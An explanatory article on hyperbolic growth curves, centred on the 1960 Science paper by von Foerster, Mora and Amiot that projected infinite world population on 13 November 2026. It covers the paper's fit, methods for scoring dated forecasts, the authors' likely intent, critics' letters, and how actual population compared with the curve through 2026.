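# Dated forecasts from hyperbolic growth curves and how they turned out

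## How a hyperbolic fit produces a date, and how the date can be scored

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity's percentage growth rate rises with its size, so that the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call that point a singularity, and its date is a property only of the fitted curve's equation. Researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to world population and to gross world product (the total value of goods and services produced worldwide in a year), and forecasters now fit other accelerating curves to the progress of AI systems. The best-known singularity date, Friday 13 November 2026, comes from a 1960 paper on world population in *Science*.

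### Three kinds of growth

A quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time never changes. Under hyperbolic growth the percentage climbs as the quantity gets bigger, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The difference is easy to miss in old data. Take round figures for world population, 1.0 billion in 1800 and 2.5 billion in 1950, and draw one curve of each kind exactly through both points (all figures in billions):

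| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1900 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1950 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1990 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 2040 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 25 |
| 2049 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 250 |

In 1900 the three curves are within about 0.3 billion of one another, but by 2040 the highest is seven times the lowest. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gives the 1900 population as 1.625 billion, which is closest to the hyperbola.

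The hyperbolic curve in the last column goes to infinity in 2050 because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting in 1800, the first doubling takes 125 years, the second 62.5, and the third a little over 31. The total never exceeds 250 years, however many doublings are added, so infinitely many fit before 2050.

Growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at a finite date. Superexponential growth, the wider class that includes hyperbolic growth, is any growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose successive doublings took 100 years, then 50, 33, 25 and 20 (100 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on). The doubling time would keep shrinking, but the total time would grow without limit, so the curve would have no singularity date. Someone who reports such a date has therefore assumed a particular kind of acceleration, which is a stronger claim than that growth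 has sped up.

### From the equation to the date

The usual starting point is a rule for how fast a population N grows:

dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

Here dN/dt is the number of people added per year, a is a constant that scales the growth, and the exponent k determines how strongly growth depends on population size. Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate, aN^(1/k). The factor N^(1/k) makes this rate rise with the population, whereas in exponential growth the rate would stay fixed at a. When k = 1, doubling the population doubles the percentage growth rate.

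The equation is closely related to the logistic curve, the standard S-shaped model of a population that levels off. The logistic equation subtracts a term in N² from exponential growth. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, adds the term instead, which replaces the plateau with a singularity.

To solve the hyperbolic equation, collect N on one side and time on the other:

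N^(−1−1/k) dN = a dt

Integrating gives −kN^(−1/k) = at + constant. The left side is negative and creeps up towards zero as N grows without limit, while the right side rises steadily, so there must be a date at which both reach zero. Call it t0. Writing the constant in terms of t0 gives N^(−1/k) = (a/k)(t0 − t), and therefore

N = K/(t0 − t)^k, where K = (k/a)^k

The bracket t0 − t is the time remaining until the singularity date. K, which sets the scale, is the population on the curve when one year remains, 250 billion in the example above. One known population and the two constants determine the date, so nobody has to enter it by hand. The online explainer *End of the world in 2026?* gives the formula t0 = t1 + (k/a)N1^(−1/k), where N1 is the population at time t1.

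Putting the solution back into the growth rate makes a and K drop out:

growth rate = k/(t0 − t)

The date t0 and the exponent k together determine the curve's annual growth rate in every year. With k = 1 and a date of 2050, the rate is 0.4% in 1800, 1% in 1950, 2% in 2000 and 10% in 2040. The doubling time in year t is (1 − 2^(−1/k))(t0 − t), which for k = 1 is half the time remaining until the date.

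For k = 1, one can also read the date off a graph. The reciprocal of the solution is 1/N = (t0 − t)/K, which falls by the same amount every year. A plot of 1/N against time is therefore a straight line that reaches zero on the singularity date. An exponential on the same plot curves and flattens out without reaching zero. Yakovenko draws this plot for world population and gets a nearly straight line from 1800 that points to zero in 2030, though the data rise above the line after 2000. Others have plotted the logarithm of N against the logarithm of the time remaining. The slope of that plot gives the exponent, but one has to choose t0 before drawing it, and Yakovenko considers it a poor way to find the date.

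The two round figures now give a date by simple arithmetic. With N in billions, 1/N falls from 1.0 in 1800 to 0.4 in 1950, or 0.004 a year. At that rate it reaches zero 100 years later, in 2050. Raising the 1950 figure by 5%, to 2.625 billion, changes the date to about 2042, and lowering it by 5% changes it to about 2059. Using Kremer's figure of 900 million for 1800 instead of 1.0 billion, and keeping 2.5 billion for 1950, gives about 2034. A proper fit uses many points, which averages out some of this sensitivity, but the accuracy of the old estimates is a separate question.

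The calculation so far assumes k = 1. Two points cannot test that assumption, because the equation has three unknowns (K, k and t0). With the same two populations, k = 0.88 gives a date of about 2032, and k = 1.14 gives about 2072. Fits to long data series have some of the same ambiguity, because a late date with a large exponent produces nearly the same curve over the past as an early date with a small one. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette, who worked with data up to 2000, tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. *End of the world in 2026?* suggests 2100 with k = 1.17 as another reasonable fit by eye. Yakovenko settles on k = 1 and 2030, after adding the data since 2000 and a term that keeps the curve finite.

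The usual explanation for such growth is a feedback in which more people have more ideas, better ideas yield more food, and more food supports more people. In Kremer's model, technology sets the number of people that the land can feed at a subsistence income, and population adjusts to that limit at once. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The growth rate of population is then also proportional to population, which is the equation above with k = 1. If each invention instead adds a fixed amount to technology, not a fixed percentage, Kremer finds that the growth rate of population is roughly proportional to the two-thirds power of population. That makes k about 1.5, and the two round figures then give a date of 2128. Because the date depends on such details,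 the feedback is a weak reason to believe any particular one, though it is a decent reason to expect acceleration. The feedback also requires that extra food keep turning into extra people, and Kremer says that this simple version does not match the levelling off of growth rates in recent decades.

### Projection and forecast

A fitted curve gives a conditional projection, such as "if growth continues as before, population goes to infinity in 2050". Given the fit, the projection follows by arithmetic, and no later event can refute it. A forecast drops the "if" and claims that growth will continue as before.

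The 1960 paper stated its condition in the subtitle, but the press dropped it within weeks. Fifteen days after the paper came out, Science News ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), with no "if". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* described the lead author as the latest to "cry extinction of the human race". "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", by the same authors, addressed the difference between projections and forecasts in *Science* on 13 April 1962. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists it among the responses to the original paper.

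Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, describes how demographers divided responsibility for projections. The statistical agency was responsible only for working out what its assumptions imply, and the user was responsible for treating the result as a forecast. In practice, he says, publishing a projection invites readers to believe that the middle figure is what will happen, while letting the author later deny having encouraged that belief.

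A forecast that assumes growth will continue as before is best scored on whether growth did continue that way, and for how long. An author who uses that condition to excuse the curve's failure cannot also claim credit for the years in which it came close.

### Scoring a date

The level test compares the size a curve predicts for a given year with the size observed. The example curve gives 4.2 billion for 1990, which is 22% below Kremer's figure of 5.3 billion.

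Whether a 22% error is large depends on how well other methods did, so a comparison with another forecast made at the same time should accompany the level test. For 1990, the exponential through the same two points is 40% too low and the straight line is 46% too low. The hyperbola is clearly the most accurate of the three, although it is also the only one that reaches infinity at a finite date. For published forecasts, the natural comparisons are an extrapolation at constant growth and the projections that demographers issued in the same years.

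The crudest way to test a singularity date is to wait for it. Taken literally, every such date fails, because no population is infinite. A looser reading treats the date as the time by which growth must have left the curve, and every date passes that test. Both results are known in advance, so only the curve's implications for the years before the date can separate a good curve from a bad one.

The growth-rate test compares the rate a curve requires in a given year, k/(t0 − t), with the observed rate. For k = 1, the required rate is 2% a year fifty years before t0, 4% at twenty-five years and 10% at ten. The highest rate in Kremer's table, which runs from one million BC to 1990, is 2.02% a year, in the 1960s. Any simple hyperbola for world population therefore requires faster growth than any in that table for roughly its last fifty years, so observers can check decades before t0 whether growth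 is approaching the required rates.

A departure from the curve also shows up sooner in the growth rate than in the level, because the level includes all the growth of earlier centuries. Suppose a population had followed the example curve until 2000, reached 5.0 billion, and its growth rate had then stayed at 2% a year instead of rising. In 2010 the population would be 6.1 billion against 6.25 billion on the curve, a gap of 2% that could pass for measurement error. Its growth rate would already be a fifth too low, at 2% against the curve's 2.5%. By 2025 the level would be 18% below the curve, and the growth rate would be half the curve's.

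The test can also run backwards. With k = 1, dividing 1 by the observed growth rate gives the number of years remaining. Yakovenko puts it this way: three hundred years ago the characteristic growth time was 300 years, and two hundred years ago it was 200. If growth really is hyperbolic, the years remaining fall by ten in every decade and the implied date stays where it is. Kremer's growth rates give the following:

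| Decade | Observed growth per year | Years remaining at mid-decade | Implied singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 0.92% | 109 | 2034 |
| 1930s | 1.08% | 93 | 2028 |
| 1940s | 1.28% | 78 | 2023 |
| 1950s | 1.82% | 55 | 2010 |
| 1960s | 2.02% | 50 | 2015 |
| 1970s | 1.86% | 54 | 2029 |
| 1980s | 1.81% | 55 | 2040 |

Through the 1950s, the number of years remaining until the singularity fell faster than the calendar advanced, but after the 1960s it stopped falling. That number stays constant when a population grows at a constant percentage and rises when growth slows. Anyone with these figures in 1990 could see that growth had not accelerated for two decades, when the nearest date still under discussion was more than thirty years away. The only remaining argument for 2050 was that growth in the 1980s, at 1.8%, was still above the roughly 1.5% that a curve aimed at 2050 required. But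 the required rate rises every year, and the observed rate had been drifting down.

The growth-rate test is noisy. Kremer's rate for 1850 to 1875, 0.40% a year, implies a singularity in 2115, while his rate for the next twenty-five years, 0.82%, implies 2010. His table also shows no growth in the thirteenth century, during the Mongol invasions, and a small decline in the fourteenth, during the Black Death. Growth resumed after both and eventually became faster than before. One slow decade is therefore weak evidence against a curve, but several in a row are much stronger evidence if the observed rate stays flat or falls while the required rate climbs.

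## The 1960 forecast of an infinite population in November 2026

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a five-page paper published in *Science* on 4 November 1960, fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of world population and found that the curve went to infinity in late 2026. Its lead author, Heinz von Foerster, was an Austrian-born physicist who taught electrical engineering at the University of Illinois and had founded the Biological Computer Laboratory there in 1958. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. None of the three was a demographer, though von Foerster had published on the growth of cell populations the year before. The US National Institutes of Health paid for part of the study.

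### From paradise to coalitions

The argument starts with a population in "paradise", where food is unlimited, the environment has no hazards and individuals do not interfere with one another. Each year, every individual has a fixed number of offspring and a fixed chance of dying, equal to one divided by the average life span. Births per head minus deaths per head, termed "productivity" in the paper, is the population's growth rate. This rate is constant in paradise, so the population grows exponentially.

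Outside paradise, crowding normally makes life harder. The usual way to allow for this is to let productivity fall in a straight line as numbers rise, which gives the logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues accept that the logistic curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well. But flies and bacteria cannot communicate adequately, so each competes with the rest in something close to a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is another's loss. People can communicate and form coalitions. In the limit, the whole population plays as a single side against nature. A larger coalition may cope better with hazards and even improve living conditions, in which case productivity rises with numbers:

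a = a0N^(1/k)

Here a is productivity, N is the population, and a0 and k are constants estimated from data. Multiplying both sides by N gives the equation for hyperbolic growth, with a0 as the scaling constant.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" presents the coalition argument tentatively, and with reason. Its only support is one sentence about the long build-up of human societies, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication. The paper links better living conditions to faster population growth by remarking that productivity reflects the standard of living "in a sense". That link was already doubtful in 1960, when richer countries generally had lower birth rates. The coalition argument also doesn't lead to this particular formula, because it would equally suit any rule in which growth rises with numbers, including rules that never produce a singularity. The paper describes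 productivity as a weak function of N, but its fit makes productivity almost exactly proportional to N. The theory therefore gives a reason to try a hyperbola, but the case for the date rests on how well the hyperbola fits.

### The data and the fit

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" uses 24 estimates of world population found in a literature search, dating from the time of Christ to 1958. It uses world totals rather than regional ones to reduce the effect of migration and local fluctuations. Its reference list includes a United Nations bulletin of 1951, the League of Nations yearbook and books by the population scholars Carr-Saunders and Willcox, but also two encyclopaedias, two editions of the *World Almanac* and a *Harpers Book of Facts* from 1906. It leaves out figures suspected of being copies of one another, but some copies probably remained because almanacs and encyclopaedias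 seldom make their own estimates. The calculations also left out the 1958 figure, according to a note at the end, which gives no reason.

They then used least squares, the standard method of choosing the constants that make the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. It gave these values:

| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | 2026.87 ± 5.50 | singularity date |
| K | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 | population on the curve one year before t0 |
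| k | 0.990 ± 0.009 | exponent |
| Root mean square deviation | about 7% | typical gap between an estimate and the curve |

With an exponent of 0.990, the curve is very nearly a simple hyperbola, which has an exponent of 1. It gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ and 2.7 billion in 1958.

Two of the numbers that the authors calculated from these constants are wrong. Their equation 8 sets the doubling time at (1 − 2^(−1/k)) times the years remaining. With k = 0.990 the multiplier is 0.503, but they printed 0.445, which gives a doubling time of about 30 years at the start of 1960 instead of about 34. Their formula K = (k/a0)^k gives a0 = 4.3 × 10^−12 with the fitted values, but they printed 5.5 × 10^−12, presumably because they divided k by K as if the exponent were exactly 1. Neither error changes the date, which came directly from the fit.

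Someone chose the day, Friday 13 November, rather than calculating it from the fit. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and in 2026 it would have been his 115th. The fit does point to that part of the year, because 0.87 of the way through 2026 is roughly 12 to 16 November. But an error of 5.5 years either way covers about 4,000 days, and the fit gave almost no reason to prefer one of them over another.

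The fitted date matches the lead author's birthday to two decimal places, which is a little suspicious because it would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred. Leaving out a single estimate could easily move the date by several months, so the authors could have nudged it, and the unexplained omission of 1958 is the kind of choice that would do so. There is no direct evidence that they did. Even if they had, the forecast would be effectively the same, because a shift of a few months is tiny next to the stated error.

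### What the ± 5.5 years covers

The error of 5.5 years measures how far the fitted date would typically move if the population estimates scattered differently around the same curve. It appears to be one standard error, since the paper later claims to predict doomsday "within approximately 10 years", about twice as much.

That calculation assumes that population follows a hyperbola and will keep doing so until the date, and that the errors in the estimates are independent. If scholars had underestimated all the ancient populations, for instance, the date would be wrong, but the scatter would not show it. Even as a measure of fit, the figure looks too precise. The exponents that Johansen and Sornette later found for dates from 2030 to 2050 cover a range about fourteen times as wide as the ± 0.009 in the 1960 paper would suggest. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they had four more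 decades of data, in which growth had begun to slow, but it gives an idea of how much the fitted exponent can vary when the data or the assumed date changes.

Most of the risk lay in the assumption that growth would continue on the curve, and the error bar does not account for that risk. The estimate of 2026.87 ± 5.50 means only that if growth followed the hyperbola to its end, the end would probably fall between about 2016 and 2038. A reader who took it as a statement about the world would have concluded that something drastic was very likely in that period.

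Von Foerster and colleagues also defend the extrapolation by saying that it goes only 4% beyond their last observation. They get this figure by comparing the 70 or so years still to come with the roughly 1,950 years since the birth of Christ. If their data had started in 1500, the same extrapolation would have been about 15%. A better measure compares the growth the curve predicts with the growth it had been tested on. On the curve, the population doubles a little less than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, then infinitely many times before the singularity date. Even if the forecast stops one year before that date, at 179 billion people, the population doubles six more times in 68 years, which is more than in the preceding two millennia.

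### Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon

To show that the date was reliable, the authors claim that Charlemagne, given the equation and the evidence available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They say the calculations are simple but do not print them.

The improvement looks impressive until one divides each error by the time that was left (the years for the three rulers are approximate):

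| Forecaster | Year | Years left until 2026.87 | Claimed error | Error as share of years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne | 800 | 1,227 | 300 | 24% |
| Elizabeth I | 1600 | 427 | 110 | 26% |
| Napoleon | 1810 | 217 | 30 | 14% |
| The authors | 1960 | 67 | 10 | 15% |

As a share of the time remaining until the predicted date, Elizabeth's error is no smaller than Charlemagne's, and the 1960 forecast's error is no smaller than Napoleon's. The error in years shrinks mainly because the date gets closer.

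An error of 300 years could come from a small error in one population estimate. If Charlemagne had only the curve's own values for the time of Christ (95 million) and for 800 (157 million), and drew a simple hyperbola through them, he would get a date of about 2040. If his figure for 800 were 7% too low, the date would move about 270 years later, and if it were 7% too high, about 190 years earlier. So the claim about Charlemagne is roughly what one should expect if the estimates lie within 7% of the curve, and it adds little to the statement that they do.

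Charlemagne had no such figures, because nobody in 800 knew the population of the world. Modern scholars produced the estimates for his time. He did not have the equation either. Its form was chosen in 1960, using data that included the 1,150 years after his reign. A proper backtest uses only what was available at the time, and this applies to the choice of model as well as the data. Someone in 800 who saw growth of less than 0.1% a year would have had little reason to prefer a hyperbola to an exponential, or to no growth at all.

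The date that the three rulers nearly hit came from the 1960 fit and was itself still a forecast. If the population had been growing exponentially, fits to later data would have given later singularity dates. The rough agreement between fits to different stretches of data therefore suggests that growth had been speeding up before 1960 in about the way the curve describes, but it cannot show that the acceleration would last another 66 years.

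The authors also ran the curve backwards, for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and a lone "Adam" 200 billion years ago, although astronomers then thought the universe was around 24 billion years old. The authors explain that their assumption of communicating individuals loses some of its meaning in the remote past. This is sensible, and in giving this explanation they concede that the equation holds only over a limited range. They did not look for a similar limit in the future, except for one that people might impose on purpose.

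### The peoplo-stat

In 1960 the public argument over population was mostly about food. Pessimists in the tradition of Thomas Malthus expected population to grow faster than the food supply, while optimists trusted technology to keep up. Von Foerster and colleagues sided with the optimists on food because people had managed to feed themselves through 100 generations and several technological revolutions. They concluded "with considerable confidence" that this would continue for at least three more generations. Famine would therefore not stop the growth, and they predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

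Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people would have to control population growth because nature would not. They proposed a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat", by analogy with a thermostat. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback, and von Foerster was a leading figure in that field. They thought stabilizing the population mattered more than the level at which it stabilized. A stable population requires zero "productivity" as they defined it, so births per head must equal deaths per head. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, the birth rate would have to fall to about half its 1960 value, with an average of just over two children per family. Delay would make this harder, because the growth rate on their curve doubles from 1.5% in 1960 to 3% in the early 1990s.

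They say almost nothing about how to bring this about. They list existing suggestions, including legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children and the loss of tax deductions. The last is space travel, for which they regret that no one could issue a permit to return. TIME reported that von Foerster himself recommended the taxes and considered them comparatively painless, which goes beyond anything in the paper.

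The birth rate did fall as recommended, and is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The world population had still grown to about 8.3 billion by 13 November 2026 (Interia, *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?*, 2026), because the fall took decades and people lived longer in the meantime.

### Joke or warning

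Several details in the text suggest that the forecast was a joke. The title sets doomsday on a Friday the thirteenth that is also the author's birthday. A note on optimists who see population growth as a supply of devoted souls cites the Book of Genesis. The central image of people being squeezed together also fits the curve poorly, because nearly all the squeezing would have to happen on the final day. One year before the end, the curve still gives each person about 760 square metres of land, and it does not reach one person per square metre until eleven hours before the singularity.

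Von Foerster had also trained as a magician in Austria. Stuart Umpleby, who studied under him, told the University of Illinois Alumni Association that von Foerster presented ideas as if pulling a rabbit out of a hat, leading an audience in one direction and finishing somewhere else. The paper follows the same pattern, starting with what seems to be an argument for the optimists and ending with everyone crushed.

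The historian MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers in the University of Illinois archives and found that the authors had first planned for humanity to "choke" to death. They changed the word to "squeezed", which MacEachern considers clearer and funnier. The files also show that *Science* later sent von Foerster a letter it meant to print. He took it for an attack and wrote a withering rebuttal, then learned at the last minute that the letter was itself a joke and hurried to revise his answer.

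This last story fits either reading. If von Foerster considered the whole thing a prank, he might have been expected to recognise one in return. But he could also have been staying in character by defending his equation against every critic, as he did in print. The episode does show that the paper's tone confused people on both sides of the correspondence.

The best evidence that von Foerster had a serious purpose is a private letter. In November 1960 a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the paper in *Time*, wrote him a long letter. She was pregnant again in middle age, with two teenage daughters, and described women whom the law and their doctors had left with no choice about bearing children. She asked him to help change the law. MacEachern reports that von Foerster replied that he was deeply touched and agreed with everything she had written, and promised to use his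 influence "in the reach of my own microscopic radius of action". He had nothing to gain by keeping up an act in private, so the reply suggests that he truly wanted lower birth rates and favoured women's choice as a means. But one sympathetic reply to a stranger cannot settle what he had in mind when he wrote the paper, and MacEachern does not claim that it does.

The complexity scientist Rocha, who talked to von Foerster about the 1960 paper, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* (2026) that the equation had two purposes. It was meant to show, tongue in cheek, how hopeless a stationary model is, and to push humanity to act before finite resources stopped its growth. Rocha was a friend and admirer writing long after the conversation, but the account agrees with what *Time* reported in 1960, when von Foerster was available to correct it. A paragraph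 after describing him as crying extinction, the *Time* article said that he did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention for a real problem.

Rocha goes further and argues that von Foerster's larger point was that extrapolation from past data fails for complex systems because they adapt. This argument is harder to find in the paper. Von Foerster and his coauthors present the peoplo-stat as something people would have to build, with extraordinary difficulty, and never predict that it would arise by itself. They also boast about how accurately one can extrapolate. Rocha connects the argument to von Foerster's second-order cybernetics, which deals with the role of the observer, but the University of Illinois Alumni Association dates that work to 1974. Von Foerster may well have come to see the paper this way later.

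*Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* contains another generous reading of the 1960 paper, in which its real implication was that a centuries-old pattern of growth was about to end. An infinite population is impossible, so the pattern had to end before 2027. But the 1960 paper gave no date for the change and expressed confidence that technology would sustain growth for three more generations. A reader in 1960 could not have learned from it that the break would begin within about a decade.

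The authors most likely meant the infinity for dramatic effect and the advice about birth rates sincerely. It is unclear how seriously they took the curve for the years in between, such as 1980 or 2000. They wrote about it as a working formula, and other people soon used it as one. Newsbomb's *Ποιοι και γιατί πίστεψαν ότι το τέλος του κόσμου έρχεται την Παρασκευή* (2026) reports that textbooks of genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation from the 1960s to the 1980s, and that the chemical industry used it before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 to argue that a growing world needed pesticides. Because people used the forecast in this way, it should be scored whatever its authors intended.

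### The letters to *Science*

The journal printed a first batch of responses on 24 March 1961, again under the heading *Doomsday*. Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) opened the exchange, which also involved Hutton, Howland and Shinbrot, and the forecast's three authors replied at the end. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports in *Apocalipsa* (2026) that critics dismissed the work as ridiculous and plainly absurd, and that the authors firmly defended their mathematics and conclusions.

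Much of the criticism concerned what IBTimes UK describes as practical limits on how quickly a human population can grow. The most obvious limit is the length of pregnancy. The curve's doubling time drops below nine months in the spring of 2025, when the curve reaches about 120 billion people. Even if every woman and girl alive gave birth to one child within those nine months, the population would grow by only half.

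The objection is correct even though the solution follows correctly from the equation. The equation contradicts the authors' definition of productivity as births per head minus deaths per head. Coalitions and technology cannot reduce deaths below zero, and births have a biological ceiling, so productivity has a maximum. The formula a = a0N^(1/k) lets it rise forever. The equation could have been at best an approximation for growth rates well below that maximum.

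A biological limit on births contradicts the forecast only in years when the curve grows faster than the limit allows. If a quarter of the population were women of childbearing age, each gave birth every second year and nobody died, the population would grow by 12.5% a year. The curve exceeds that rate only from about 2019, when it reaches 23 billion. A critic in 1961 could therefore have used the limit to rule out an infinite population, but not to show that the curve would be wrong in 1970 or 1990. That would have required a reason to think that birth rates would fall long before they reached any biological limit.

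Ansley Coale, a demographer at Princeton, responded to the forecast in a letter that *Science* published in June 1961 under the heading "Population Density and Growth". The letter ran over two pages and the forecasters' reply over six. Their theory depends on the relation between density and growth, which they could have checked themselves. Their graph marks the 1958 population densities of Japan, India, Europe, the Soviet Union and Africa. Europe was far more crowded than Africa, yet its population was growing more slowly. If larger numbers raise productivity, as the theory assumes, Europe's population should have been growing faster.

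Inventions spread between regions, so a region may benefit from the size of the whole world's population and not only its own, as Kremer's later model assumes. This gives the coalition theory a possible defence, because only the world total would then matter and regional comparisons would not test the theory. But the only evidence for the theory would then be the history of the world as a whole, from which the authors took their three constants. The defence also doesn't explain why the most industrialised regions, where communication was best, had the lower birth rates. This difference was the central fact about population growth for demographers, who worked from fertility and mortality in each region and age group. They had the stronger position on what drives growth, but that doesn't settle whether their projections for the following decades were any better than the hyperbola.

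The authors returned to the subject in 1962 with a two-page piece on projections and forecasts. The distinction gives them a good defence of the infinite population, which they had projected on the condition that growth continued along the same curve. They spent the last part of the original paper urging readers to slow that growth, and the projection would not be false if growth slowed.

Not everything von Foerster, Mora and Amiot wrote was conditional. They stated without an "if" that "We can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and that Charlemagne could have predicted the date "accurately". They were also confident that technology would keep pace for three more generations, which is an ordinary forecast based on past success. It is also odd to give an error of ± 5.5 years for a date that one does not expect to arrive.

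After defending the article, von Foerster wrote about human demography again in *The Numbers of Man, Past and Future*, a report his laboratory issued in 1966, although MacEachern says he never did. By then, mostly other people kept the equation in circulation, including Umpleby, who was still comparing it with new population figures in *Science* in 1987.

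## How world population compared with the 1960 curve, 1960 to 2026

The 1960 curve passed today's population of 8.3 billion in August 2004, so by its final day the forecast was 22 years ahead of the actual population. Until late 1993, however, the world had more people than the curve predicted, and articles in *Science* in 1975 and 1987 found population on or ahead of schedule.

### Predicted and observed population

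The observed figures below come from the UN's 2024 revision, which gives estimates up to 2023 and projections after that. The curve's values come from the formula N = 179/(2026.87 − t)^0.990, using the constants that von Foerster and colleagues published. The last two columns show a simpler forecast that someone could have made in 1960 by growing that year's population at about 1.8% a year, Kremer's rate for the 1950s. All figures are in billions, for 1 July.

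| Year | Observed | 1960 curve | Error | Constant 1.8% growth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.02 | 2.81 | −7% | 3.02 | 0% |
| 1965 | 3.33 | 3.04 | −9% | 3.30 | −1% |
| 1970 | 3.69 | 3.31 | −11% | 3.60 | −2% |
| 1975 | 4.07 | 3.62 | −11% | 3.94 | −3% |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 4.01 | −10% | 4.31 | −3% |
| 1987 | 5.05 | 4.72 | −7% | 4.88 | −3% |
| 1990 | 5.33 | 5.10 | −4% | 5.15 | −3% |
| 1995 | 5.76 | 5.91 | +3% | 5.63 | −2% |
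| 2000 | 6.17 | 7.01 | +14% | 6.16 | 0% |
| 2010 | 7.02 | 11.2 | +60% | 7.36 | +5% |
| 2020 | 7.89 | 28.6 | +263% | 8.79 | +12% |
| 2025 | 8.23 | 131 | 16 times too high | 9.62 | +17% |

In 1960 the curve was already about 200 million below world population, because it was a least-squares fit to two thousand years of estimates and did not have to pass through the latest one. The gap widened to 11% in the 1970s because population grew faster than the curve. It then narrowed to 7% by 1987 and 4% by 1990, and population fell below the curve around the end of 1993.

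Figures published at the time give nearly the same date. Cohen (1992) wrote in *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* that the population would be about 5.5 billion when the article appeared that November, when the curve was at 5.45 billion. Moffett (1994) gave about 5.6 billion for the summer of 1994, when the curve was at 5.7 billion.

After that the two separated quickly. The world's population grew from four billion in 1974 to five billion in 1987, and each of the next three billions took 11 or 12 years, so growth since the 1970s has been almost linear. On the curve, the same four increases take a little over nine years, then about six, four and a half, and three. The curve reaches 96 billion at the start of 2025 and adds another 35 billion in the following six months.

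The low start made the forecast look accurate for longer. A curve 7% higher throughout, with the same singularity date, would have matched today's estimate for 1960, but population would have fallen behind it in 1987 instead of 1993. The original curve later grew too fast, and in the early 1990s that error cancelled out the low start.

Retrospective accounts disagree about when the curve failed, mostly because they use different standards. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s. That matches the growth rate, which had just dropped below the rate the curve required, but the curve was still about 10% too low and was getting closer to the observed population. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, describes population as still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the 1960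 paper and the predicted date. *modeling hyperexponential growth* (2018), a set of course slides from the American university RPI, describes population as tracking the equation until around 1999. The curve was 11% too high by then, but an error of that size is hard to see on a logarithmic graph covering two thousand years.

The choice of data matters less. Each 1% change in the population estimates moves the crossing by about eight months, and the UN's revisions have usually been roughly 1%. Its estimate for 2010, for example, has risen from 6.90 to 7.02 billion, a little under 2%.

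The 1960 paper reported a typical gap of 7% between the curve and its historical population estimates. The curve was within 7% of the actual population in 1960 and again from 1987 to 1997. It was more than 7% too low from 1961 to 1986, and has been more than 7% too high since 1998. The curve therefore never tracked population closely for long. Still, a 10% underestimate over twenty years is respectable for a formula with three constants, and it is hardly evidence against a warning about population growth.

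### "On target" and "ahead of schedule"

The mathematician James Serrin checked the forecast in "Is Doomsday on Target?" (*Science*, 11 July 1975) and found that population was on the curve or somewhat ahead of it. Current estimates put the world population at that time at 4.07 billion, compared with 3.62 billion on the curve, the largest lead in the record.

The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner made a related calculation in the same year. According to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018), he found that 54 years remained from 1972, which again gives 2026. He used a simple hyperbola with a growth constant of 5.0 × 10^−12 per person per year, which is about 1.85% a year for the roughly 3.7 billion people of the early 1970s. The actual growth rate was close to that at the time, but it was falling, while the rate the curve required was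 rising.

In September 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in the same journal. The title was correct about the size of the population. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) had put it at about 5 billion that April, when the curve gave 4.7 billion. There was also little sign of a new slowdown, since the same item mentioned a Population Reference Bureau report that births worldwide had begun to increase again.

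But population's lead over the curve had shrunk from 12% of the curve's value in 1975 to 7% in 1987. Population was growing at about 1.8% a year. If it had kept growing at that rate from its 1987 level, the curve would have caught up in the middle of 1994, within a year of when it actually did. Anyone comparing the two growth rates when Umpleby wrote could therefore have predicted when the curve would overtake population, without a theory of why people have children.

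Umpleby made a larger claim in "The Scientific Revolution in Demography" (1990), which compared the dispute between demographers and natural scientists to the revolutions described by the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in which a new theory displaces an established one. He said that demographers assumed stability while natural scientists observed instability, and that only the natural scientists allowed for people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources. By 1990, however, growth had not sped up for two decades, and population fell behind the curve less than four years later.

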